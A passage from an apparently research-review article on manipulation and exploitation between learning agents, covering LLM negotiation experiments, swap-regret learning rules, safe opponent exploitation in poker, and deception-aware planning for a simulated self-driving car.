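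Instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. The prompts stated how much each side's profit would shrink with every extra round, and both sides saw both figures. In the mixed pairings, buyers got 80.6% of the profit when delay reduced the seller's profit much more than their own, but only 46.1% when the reverse was true. A model with a poor record may therefore have had poor instructions. All nine models still divided the profit more evenly than the theory of the game predicts, so even the favoured side got less than it could have.

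### Knowing what the other side wants

The deceptive players in the simulations had an accurate model of their opponent and used that model to plan. Language models may be able to model an opponent accurately without being able to plan this way. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiate the sale of a car, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had its own preferences, and in some conditions it also received a ranked summary of the other agent's preferences.

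Each condition had 100 negotiations. The scores below run from 0, an agent's worst acceptable result, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer but not the seller. The seller's score fell by 0.044, although this drop is less than twice its standard error and could be partly chance. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, the buyer's average is about the same whether or not the seller is informed, while the seller's falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 when it is informed.

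Cosentino and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified most of the other side's main priorities. The buyer's accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. But when agents moved toward what the other side wanted, they usually failed to get something they valued in return. For example, sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred without getting a noticeably higher price.

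Cosentino and colleagues tried a simple remedy, but it did not help. Before every offer, they required both agents to name one thing to give up and one thing to ask for. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. The agents could state sensible trades one at a time but did not combine them into a plan over several rounds.

An opponent could still exploit predictable habits. In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues also found strong correlations between opening and final prices when models bargained with themselves, 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations may overstate the effect, because the study measures both prices relative to the same seller's cost and buyer's value.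 Even if every game opened at 60 and closed at 50, the adjusted prices would still tend to rise and fall together as costs and values changed between games. A better test would deliberately vary only the opening offer.

People seem to adjust to their situation more than language models do, at least small ones. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiations over a house with negotiations between copies of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 difference.

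Shah and colleagues then changed the models' bargaining power by varying their time pressure and their alternatives to a deal. When GPT-4o-mini also had information about the house and its neighbourhood, its typical price stayed at $225,000 in all six situations, whether the buyer or the seller was stronger. An opponent could exploit this habit without teaching the model anything. But all four models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so this comparison is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

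### Agents that bargain for real people

Some companies already use language models to negotiate. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also describe *Project Deal*, a trial in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' personal belongings without a person approving each step. Agents running on more capable models got higher prices when selling and paid lower prices when buying than agents running on weaker models.

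This trial was closer to ordinary life than the laboratory work, because the items belonged to real people. It involved only Claude models, so it fits the finding that a stronger model gets better terms than a weaker one from the same company, but doesn't test the more uneven pattern between companies. It also doesn't show that the stronger agents manipulated how the weaker ones learned.

The difference affects what a user should do. Someone whose agent just bargains badly could switch to a better model, or have a separate program check every contract for a loss before the agent accepts it. Neither step would be enough for an agent that keeps learning from its opponents, because a stronger model can still learn the wrong lesson from a generous opening, and each deal in a damaging series may look profitable on its own.

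## Which learning rules cannot be manipulated?

An agent that keeps learning from its opponents can partly protect itself through its choice of learning rule. In the three-column game, an exploiter with a Stackelberg value of 0 still earned 900 over 1,000 rounds against a learner that had no regret. A learner that kept separate records for each of its own actions would have detected the problem.

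### Counting swaps

Swap regret uses such separate records. Let a be the exploiter's move in a round, b the learner's move and u the learner's payoff. A swap rule π names a replacement for each of the learner's actions, which may be the same action. Then

swap regret = the largest value, over all swap rules π, of Σ [u(a, π(b)) − u(a, b)]

where the sum runs over all rounds. Ordinary regret considers only the rules that replace every action with the same one. The table gives the totals for the learner in the three-column game.

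| Learner's action | Exploiter's moves in those rounds | Learner earned | With Left | With Mid | With Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| Right | 450 Bottom | 0 | −450 | 450 | 0 |

The best swap rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Mid. It gains 450, so swap regret is 0.45 a round. In Deng and colleagues' original game, which uses a shrinking number instead of 0.1, swap regret approaches 0.5 a round.

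A no-swap-regret learner has swap regret per round that falls toward zero whatever the opponent does. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to build one from ordinary no-regret rules, which Hartline explains in his review. The learner runs one copy of an ordinary rule for each action. The copy for Left, for example, learns what to play in place of Left. Each copy weights a round's payoffs by the probability with which the learner played that copy's action. The learner then chooses a mix of actions such that drawing an action from the mix and following the advice of that action's copy would produce the same mix.

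This learner escapes the trap soon after round 550, when Left's copy begins to recommend Right. Right's copy has almost no record from the first half of the game, because the learner rarely played Right then. It now records the exploiter playing Bottom, against which Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0, so it soon recommends Mid, as does Mid's copy. The only mix that these recommendations leave unchanged is Mid every time, so the learner plays Mid and the exploiter loses 2 a round instead of earning 2.

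The extra records slow learning down. With k actions, the best bound Hartline gives for this method is √k times his bound for ordinary regret. A learner with three actions therefore needs three times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

### Why the exploiter gets no more than its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the frequencies of the exploiter's moves form a mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, b must be close to a best reply to that strategy, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing b with another action. If b is a best reply, the exploiter could have committed to the same strategy and received the same reply, so it earned no more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds, on average. The same holds for each of the learner's actions, and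 so for the whole game.

In the three-column game, the exploiter earned nothing in the 550 rounds when the learner played Left, which was a best reply to the exploiter's mix. It earned all 900 in the other 450 rounds, when the learner played Right, which was not a best reply.

A learner with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret rule, because its low regret implies low swap regret.

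Hartline's version of the proof also bounds how much an exploiter can gain from a learner's swap regret. If the learner's swap regret is r a round, the exploiter averages at most V + C × r, where V is the exploiter's Stackelberg value and C depends on the game. In the three-column game, C is 2, and the exploiter's 0.9 a round is exactly twice the learner's swap regret of 0.45.

C can be much larger, and protection then arrives slowly. Hartline gives an example like this one, with the exploiter's payoff first:

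| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The exploiter earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, but the learner's best response to Up is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner loses only 0.01 by staying on Left, so C is 100. If the learner uses exponential weights tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1 and the exploiter always plays Up, the exploiter averages about 0.40 a round over 10,000 rounds and still about 0.08 over a million. The exploiter never changes its play, so its profit comes from the learner's slow response to a small difference in its own payoffs rather than from manipulation.

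Low swap regret also does not reduce the Stackelberg value. In the Up-Down game, a no-swap-regret column player still gets about 2/3 per round, compared with 1 at equilibrium.

### Building a game to suit the weakness

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If some sequence of payoffs gives a learner swap regret of R, they can construct a game in which an exploiter earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would bring.

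The construction first gives the exploiter moves that reproduce the sequence of payoffs, so that the learner behaves as it did before. It then sets the exploiter's payoff in each round to half of what the learner would have gained from the best swap rule. Replaying the sequence therefore earns the exploiter half of R. A fixed strategy earns the exploiter at most 0, because a learner that best-responds to it has nothing to gain from a swap.

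For the learner in the three-column game, the best swap replaces Right with Mid, and the recipe gives the exploiter these payoffs:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original game had −2 and 2 in the last column, so the recipe nearly recreates it. The exploiter now earns 225, half of 450.

Among no-regret rules, the non-manipulable ones are exactly those with low swap regret. Outside that class, a learner that always plays Left is also non-manipulable, because no opponent can do better against it than with one fixed reply, but it may do very badly. A no-regret rule with high swap regret is manipulable in some game, but not necessarily in every game. Exponential weights, for example, is safe in constant-sum games.

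### Learning rules as menus

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by the outcomes that an opponent can reach against them. It describes an outcome by how often each pair of moves occurs, because these frequencies determine both players' average payoffs. A rule's "menu" is the set of outcomes that an opponent can bring about in the long run. When a learner commits to a rule, the opponent in effect picks its favourite outcome from that rule's menu.

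All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu. It contains every outcome in which the exploiter plays a fixed mix and the learner best-responds, and all averages of such outcomes. Every other no-regret rule's menu contains these outcomes too, because a no-regret learner comes to best-respond to a fixed mix. Those menus may also contain other outcomes. In the three-column game, the menu of exponential weights also includes the outcome the exploiter chose: Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5%, and Bottom and Right in 45%.

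Extra outcomes never hurt the opponent, but they can hurt or help the learner. One rule dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it against every opponent, and more in the long run against some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal. They also find large classes of games in which exponential weights and related rules are not Pareto-optimal.

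A no-regret menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. The proof covers menus with flat sides, so applying it to exponential weights required finding games in which that algorithm has such a menu. In the three-column game, the exploiter's favourite outcome gives the learner an average of 0, the lowest a no-regret learner can get, and it isn't on the no-swap-regret menu. Roughly, adding such an outcome to the menu can't help the learner, because an opponent who couldn't pick it would have to pick something at least as good for the learner.

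The rule that dominates exponential weights is often not a no-swap-regret rule, because some of the extra outcomes that a manipulable rule allows are good for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

### When the learner has private information

A learner whose payoffs depend on private information can be manipulated even if it keeps its swap regret low in each situation separately. In the auction described earlier, the seller gave the item away for half the game and then charged 1. The buyer could choose between only two bids, so by keeping its regret low at each value, it also kept its swap regret low at each value. The seller still earned more than it could have with any fixed price.

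Mansour and colleagues instead treat a whole plan, such as "buy when the item is worth 1 or 1/2, but not when it is worth 1/4", as a single action. The buyer followed this plan in the last third of the game, when the item always cost 1. Buying only when the item was worth 1 would have saved the buyer 1/2 per round in the quarter of those rounds when it was worth 1/2, for a total of T/24 over a game of T rounds. Looking only at the rounds when the item was worth 1/2 would hide this loss, because the free items from the first half of the game offset it.

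If the buyer randomises, the same behaviour can come from different mixtures of plans. A buyer that buys half the time at each of two values could be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or mixing two plans that each buy at only one of the values. A swap rule would change these two mixtures differently, so the buyer's regret depends on which mixture is used. Mansour and colleagues define polytope swap regret using the mixture that gives the learner the least regret, and prove that a learner who keeps it low prevents the exploiter from getting more than its Stackelberg value. But the running time and regret bound of their method both grow with the number of plans, which is already 59,049 with three actions and ten possible values.

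*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a standard that takes less computation to meet and is calculated from the overall frequencies of play. Keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability in games with private information and in games with several moves in sequence, such as poker and bargaining. This equivalence assumes that the learner sees the opponent's moves. If it sees only what each of its own options would have earned, polytope swap regret is the right standard. The paper also gives an efficient rule against which an exploiter's total gain over its Stackelberg value grows only like √T. A learner can keep profile swap regret low even though calculating its exact value for a finished game is NP-hard.

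### Several learners at once

Low swap regret protects one learner against one exploiter, but it doesn't always protect a group of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an exploiter and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the exploiter. The exploiter earns 1 if the two learners choose different numbers.

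If the exploiter alternates between 0 and 1, the two actions' records stay almost equal, so each learner picks at random with nearly even odds. The learners choose different actions in half the rounds, and the exploiter earns about 1/2 per round.

The exploiter earns less from a fixed strategy than from alternating between its moves. If it favours 1, both learners learn to play 1 and rarely differ. If it tosses a fair coin, one side will still get ahead by chance, and because both learners see the same tosses, they will favour the same move. When each plays 1 with probability 0.6, for example, they differ in only 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of rounds. Alternating prevents these chance leads, so the exploiter keeps earning more by changing its move every round, even though both learners have low swap regret.

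The proof for one learner fails here because the exploiter's payoff depends on the two learners' replies together, and no fixed strategy produces the same pairs of replies as alternation. The exploiter's gain is small. Collina and colleagues prove that it is at least about 0.00001 a round, and a rough calculation for the learning speed they use gives about 0.015. The learners lose nothing, since each matches the exploiter about half the time either way.

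If the learners shared secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues' fix therefore relies only on the exploiter's past moves, which everyone can see. The learners try to keep the overall record of play close to a target set. This set consists of averages of outcomes in which the exploiter plays a fixed mix of moves and the learners respond with an equilibrium among themselves.

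Before each round, every learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an artificial game and plays its part in it. The learners keep their real payoffs in this game, but the exploiter's payoff measures how far a move would push the record in the direction it has already strayed from the target. At equilibrium, no move by the real exploiter can push the record further in that direction than the target allows. The distance from the target after T rounds is therefore at most √(2/T), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. In case one learner abandons the scheme, Collina and colleagues have each learner compare its payoffs with the scheme's predictions and switch to an ordinary no-swap-regret rule if they differ too much.

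A further addition lets the exploiter signal, through its early moves, which equilibrium it wants the learners to play. It can then get any outcome in the target set with a fixed strategy and has no reason to vary its play. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability mainly because a steady opponent is easier for the learners to deal with, but the addition can also raise the exploiter's payoff. In the example, if the exploiter tosses a fair coin, it is an equilibrium for one learner always to play 0 and the other always to play 1, since each matches half the time whatever it does. Under the repaired rules, the exploiter can get the learners to play this equilibrium and earn about 1 a round, twice what it earned by alternating.

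Computing an equilibrium in every round can take a very long time in large games, and there is a fairly short proof that this slowness is unavoidable. The proof starts with two learners playing any two-player game and adds an exploiter whose payoff is whatever one of the learners could gain by deviating. The exploiter profits whenever the learners are far from equilibrium, so rules that hold its average profit near zero must play close to an equilibrium in most rounds. Anyone could then find an approximate equilibrium by picking a round at random. If such rules were fast, this would be a fast way to find approximate equilibria in all two-player games, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result concerns games in general, and Collina and colleagues note that efficient rules exist for some auctions.

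### When the learner knows something about its opponent

A no-swap-regret rule assumes nothing about the opponent's payoffs, and a learner with good information about them can sometimes do better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learner can add any no-regret outcome to the no-swap-regret menu. The opponent signals in the early rounds that it wants this outcome, and both players then follow a schedule that produces it. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches to a no-swap-regret rule for the rest of the game.

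In the three-column game, a learner who knows the exploiter's payoffs could offer to repeat this five-round cycle:

| Rounds | Exploiter | Learner | Exploiter's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Bottom | Right | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Bottom | Mid | −2 | 1 |

The exploiter averages 0.4 a round and the learner 0.24. Against a plain no-swap-regret rule, the exploiter could earn at most 0 and the learner would earn between 0 and 0.1, so both gain from the offer. The learner has no regret, because it earns 1.2 per cycle and would earn only 1 by always playing Mid. But it has swap regret, because Mid would have done better than Right in two of the rounds. By the test described above, the enlarged menu is still Pareto-optimal.

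The offer can hurt a learner that is wrong about its opponent's payoffs. Suppose the opponent actually gets 3 from Bottom and Right, −3 from Top and Right, 1 from Bottom and Mid, and 0 when the learner plays Left. Without the offer, the opponent's best plan is to play Bottom every round, which gives the learner 1. With the offer, the opponent prefers the cycle, which gives it an average of 1.4 but lowers the learner's payoff to 0.24.

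*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to weigh such risks. The learner has a list of possible opponents and a probability for each. It assigns each opponent an outcome in which the learner has no regret and which that opponent likes at least as much as anything else on the menu. A computer can find the best such assignment, and a learning rule that produces it, in polynomial time.

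A learner willing to accept regret can also make threats, such as Column's threat in the Up-Down game to keep replying Left until Row always plays Up. Finding the best rule of this kind is harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method is efficient only if the game or the list of opponents is small, and they prove that an important part of the problem is NP-hard. But they give an efficient rule for a learner that wants to maximise its payoff against the worst opponent on the list. The rule starts with an optimistic target and lowers it whenever the target proves unattainable.

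All these plans assume that the opponent knows the learner's rule and responds in its own best interest. An exploiter who overlooks the five-round cycle just faces a no-swap-regret learner. But if Row overlooks Column's threat, Column lowers both players' payoffs by carrying it out.

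## Can an agent use a model of its opponent without becoming exploitable?

A no-swap-regret learner works only from past payoffs, so it may need many rounds to exploit even a simple weakness in its opponent. A player with a good model of the opponent could exploit the weakness immediately. But the model may be wrong, or the opponent may have deliberately led the player to form it.

### What a biased opponent is worth

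Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has been playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the bias is real, always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. If the bias was bait, the opponent switches to scissors and wins 1 a round from the learner until the learner reacts. Always playing paper is therefore worthwhile only if the bias is more than 80% likely to be real.

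The learner could compromise by playing paper in a third of the rounds, picked at random, and its equilibrium strategy in the rest. This cuts both the gain and the loss to a third of what they would be if it always played paper. A better compromise moves probability from scissors to paper and keeps the probability of rock the same.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff against the biased opponent | Payoff against a best-responding opponent |
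|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.083 | −0.167 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest risks as much as the random compromise but earns twice as much, because rock beats scissors, the move that beats paper. Switching to paper every time triples the risk but raises the gain by only half.

### Trusting the model part of the time

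McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed capping the learner's possible loss and choosing, within that cap, the strategy that does best against the model. Finding that strategy directly takes too much computation in all but small games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response, which is easier to compute. The learner assumes that its opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy, then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

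In the example above, the learner plays its equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3, because the free part of the opponent can avoid rock often enough to even out the overall mix. When p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the learner plays rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds. Above 8/9, it always plays paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. In a zero-sum game, the free part of the opponent does whatever hurts the learner most, so the learner's payoff in the modified game is

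p × payoff against the model + (1 − p) × worst-case payoff

If an equally safe strategy earned more against the model, it would also earn more here, and the learner would have chosen it instead.

They tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted response to each model. They chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand. The table gives winnings in millibets a hand. The averages cover the seven programs and an eighth that plays close to equilibrium.

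| Target | Best response, against its target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against its target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Five of the seven best responses lost money on average. Every best response aimed at another program lost to A60, even though A60 is so weak that the near-equilibrium program beat it by 93. The restricted responses all made money on average. But the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 without modelling its opponents, so a restricted response is mainly worth using against its target or a similar program.

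Johanson and colleagues also used a learning rule to choose among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two unfamiliar competition programs, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while a player that chose among best responses did poorly. None of the opponents tried to mislead the modeller, so these experiments tested inaccurate models but not ones an opponent had deliberately planted. The exploitability figures come from a simplified version of poker, and the responses may be more exploitable in the full game.

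### Risking only gifts

A restricted response can lose the same amount in every round, even if the opponent has made no mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm set a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), requiring the learner's expected total to be at least what equilibrium play would guarantee. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no exploiting strategy could meet such a standard.

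Their solution is to keep an account of the opponent's gifts:

new balance = old balance + expected payoff against the opponent's move − value of the game

The balance starts at 0, and the learner may use a strategy only if its exploitability is no greater than the balance. The balance is calculated from the expected payoff of the learner's mixed strategy, so a lucky win doesn't count as a gift.

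Gifts exist only if the opponent can play something that is not a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns 0 on average against an even mix. While the learner plays safely, an exploiter can therefore play rock as often as it likes without losing anything on average. The learner's balance stays at 0, so it is never lured into overplaying paper, but it also can't profit from an opponent who really does prefer rock.

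Now suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "forfeit", which always loses 1. If it forfeits once, the learner's balance rises to 1. The learner could risk this on one round of paper, or on three rounds of playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. If the opponent then returns to its real bias toward rock, the first option earns 0.25 on average and the second earns 0.5 in total. If the forfeit was bait, the opponent can expect to win back at most the 1 it gave up.

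In poker, a single hand shows only how the opponent played the cards it held, so when the algorithm updates the balance, it assumes the opponent would have played all its other possible cards in the most damaging way. McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm also kept a running allowance, but it added a small, shrinking amount every round whether or not the opponent had made a mistake. Its safety guarantee therefore holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

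Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute in large poker games. Jeary and Turrini instead measure gifts relative to the worst payoff the learner's starting strategy could receive. Suppose the learner starts with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, which loses at most 0.1 a round on average. An opponent playing the equilibrium then adds an average of 0.1 a round to the balance without making any mistake. After about nine rounds, the balance is large enough for the learner to play paper with certainty for one round, which risks 0.9 more than its starting strategy does. The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the learner may lose 0.1 a round indefinitely.

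### Checking a strategy before playing it

A recent method sets a limit on exploitability and checks every strategy against it before use. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker:

1. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation.
2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if a confidence interval places it more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium play. Against a fixed opponent, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most about 5%.
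3. It builds a model from the smallest deviations that fit the data, and computes restricted responses to that model.
4. It calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win from each candidate strategy, and rejects any that could lose more than 0.15 chips a hand.

The fourth step doesn't use the model, so a planted model can make the agent choose an unprofitable strategy but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. Li and Huang compared this agent with others over 800-hand matches against 24 opponents. The table gives average gains in chips per hand at the end of the match.

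| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.15 |

The half-and-half player gained slightly more but was almost 14 times as exploitable. A best response to a nearly balanced opponent is still extreme. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best reply is to play paper every time.

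Li and Huang also tested the get-taught-and-exploited problem with an opponent that showed a strong bias, waited for the agent to respond, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the limit.

This caution makes the agent miss a lot of possible winnings. It exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents, and small biases spread over many situations took especially long to confirm. Of twelve opponents with such biases, it exploited one in matches of 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the agent gained nothing in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely. The limit applies to each hand separately, so an agent that always used its full allowance could expect to lose as much as 120 chips in 800 hands.

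The safety check took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, while computing a candidate strategy took 6.6 seconds. But the check works through the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go or full-scale poker. Some methods for larger games adjust the strategy only for the part of the game still to be played. Jeary and Turrini describe one, Safe Exploitation Search, that limits risk relative to the agent's original strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) warns that methods that try to balance safety and exploitation may not always be safe or raise profits, and proposes a new standard, "adaptation safety", for agents that adjust during play.

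### Faking a preference

A player who commits first needs to know its opponent's payoffs as well as its behavior. If it doesn't know the payoffs, it can try different commitments and observe the replies, but the follower can mislead it by replying as if it had other preferences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan et al., 2019) considers attackers who do this to a defender.

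In the Up-Down game, Column, the follower, can gain by acting as if it had different preferences. Column actually prefers Right once Row plays Up more than a third of the time, and at that point Row earns about 3.67 and Column 0.67. Suppose Column instead replies Left until Row plays Up more than 90% of the time. These refusals to play Right work like a threat, but Row mistakes them for the preferences of a player who values Left against Down at 18 instead of 1. Row still does better by getting Right than by settling for Left, so it plays Up just over 90% of the time. Column's payoff rises to about 1.8, and Row's falls to about 3.1.

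Row can limit the manipulation by deciding in advance how to treat each kind of follower, instead of always making the best commitment for the preferences it has inferred. For example, Row could play Up 35% of the time against a follower who seems ordinary, but 31% against one who seems to demand 90%. An ordinary Column then earns 0.70 by replying honestly. If it pretends to be demanding, it has to keep replying Left, which earns only 0.69, so it has no reason to pretend.

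Row earns less under this policy when it meets a follower who really is demanding, because that follower replies Left and Row gets 1.69 instead of 3.1. With these numbers, the policy beats treating every follower as what it appears to be only if fewer than about 28% of followers are really demanding. Row also has to keep to the policy even when it would earn more by giving in, and Column has to know that Row will keep to it.

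### Planning for an opponent who misleads

A learner can also take its own future learning into account when it plans. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a simulated self-driving car that meets someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can move across the road at up to 2 metres a second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can cross at up to 8 metres a second but only in one direction. The car updates its probabilities for the two types as it watches.

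The planner treats the situation as a zero-sum game in which the person tries to stop the car from getting through safely. The game's state includes the car's beliefs as well as everyone's position, so the planner accounts for how each movement would change those beliefs. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car turned left, which drew the person into a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian. The car then passed safely on the other side.

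To avoid preparing for everything, the planner assumes that the person's next movement will fit at least one type that the car currently considers reasonably likely. With a threshold of 20%, for example, the car ignores movements that only a Segway rider could make while it gives that type a probability of 10%, but it plans for the possibility that the probability will rise again.

In a simplified version that Hu and colleagues could solve almost exactly, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials as long as this assumption held. It took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a car that always guarded against both types. The full version needed an approximate policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows its results against people trained to cause failures (collisions or leaving the road). Unfinished trips include failures and trips that ran out of time.

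| Car's approach | Failures, assumption holds | Unfinished, assumption holds | Failures, person may break assumption | Unfinished, person may break assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 40.7% | 40.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Drop unlikely types | 31.2% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Always guard against every type | 22.3% | 84.6% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Plan for deception | 5.7% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

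Planning for deception worked much better than the other approaches when the person made only movements that the car considered likely enough to plan for. When the person was free to make other movements, failures rose more than sixfold. This car had the same kind of blind spot as the deceived receiver in the ultimatum game, although the car's was temporary. Lowering the likelihood threshold would shrink the blind spot, but would also make the car more like the one that guarded against everything and rarely finished its trip.

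### Becoming harder to predict

The agent may also try to stop its opponent from building a useful model in the first place. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, train agents to succeed at a task while misleading a simple predictor. After each practice game, the training program fits a decision tree to some of the agent's moves and tests how accurately it predicts others. The agent's final reward is

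[(1 − λ) × task result + λ × (1 − 2A)] × time remaining

where the task result is 1 for success and −1 for failure, A is the predictor's accuracy, and λ sets the importance of being unpredictable. If λ is 0.5, a success that the tree predicts perfectly earns nothing, while a success that it predicts a quarter of the time earns 0.75 for each remaining time step.

In a grid world, the agent had to reach a goal while an opponent placed obstacles in its way. In a second game, a "minnow" had to cross an arena without being caught by a "shark". A λ of about 0.8 in the grid world and 0.5 in the shark game best balanced success and unpredictability. Higher values tended to make agents erratic and more likely to fail. The ordinary minnow took a fairly direct route, while the one trained with a λ of 0.5 swam briefly toward the shark, drew it inward by weaving gently, and slipped past.

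Random noise alone didn't explain this. When Shymanski and colleagues added enough noise to an ordinary minnow to match the other's randomness, the predictor still anticipated the ordinary minnow's moves better. But the shark always steered toward the minnow's current position and didn't model its behavior. The experiment therefore shows that the agents were hard for a small decision tree to predict, but not whether they would lose less to an opponent that modeled them. Shymanski and colleagues leave tests against adaptive opponents and stronger predictors to future work.

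An agent can also be hard to predict and still be exploitable. If a rock-paper-scissors player tosses a coin to choose between rock and paper, an opponent can't predict each move, but by always playing paper the opponent wins half of the rounds on average and never loses.

### When interests partly coincide

A player can cap its own losses in any game, because its worst-case payoff doesn't depend on what the opponent wants. The self-driving car's planner does this by planning for a pedestrian who wants it to fail, although real pedestrians also want to avoid a collision. But Li and Huang's check measures how much the opponent could win, which equals the learner's loss only in a zero-sum game. In a mixed-motive game, the check would have to measure the learner's own worst-case payoff instead.

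Restricted Nash response loses its safety guarantee for a similar reason. Its proof relies on the free part of the opponent hurting the learner as much as possible, but an opponent in a mixed-motive game may earn more by doing something else. In Hawk-Dove, the best reply to hawk is dove, which gives the hawk 3. A learner that expects a best reply can therefore choose hawk even if it puts very little trust in its model, and it will earn 0 against an opponent that always plays hawk, although playing dove would have guaranteed it 1. A method for these games has to consider a best-responding opponent and a worst-case opponent separately.

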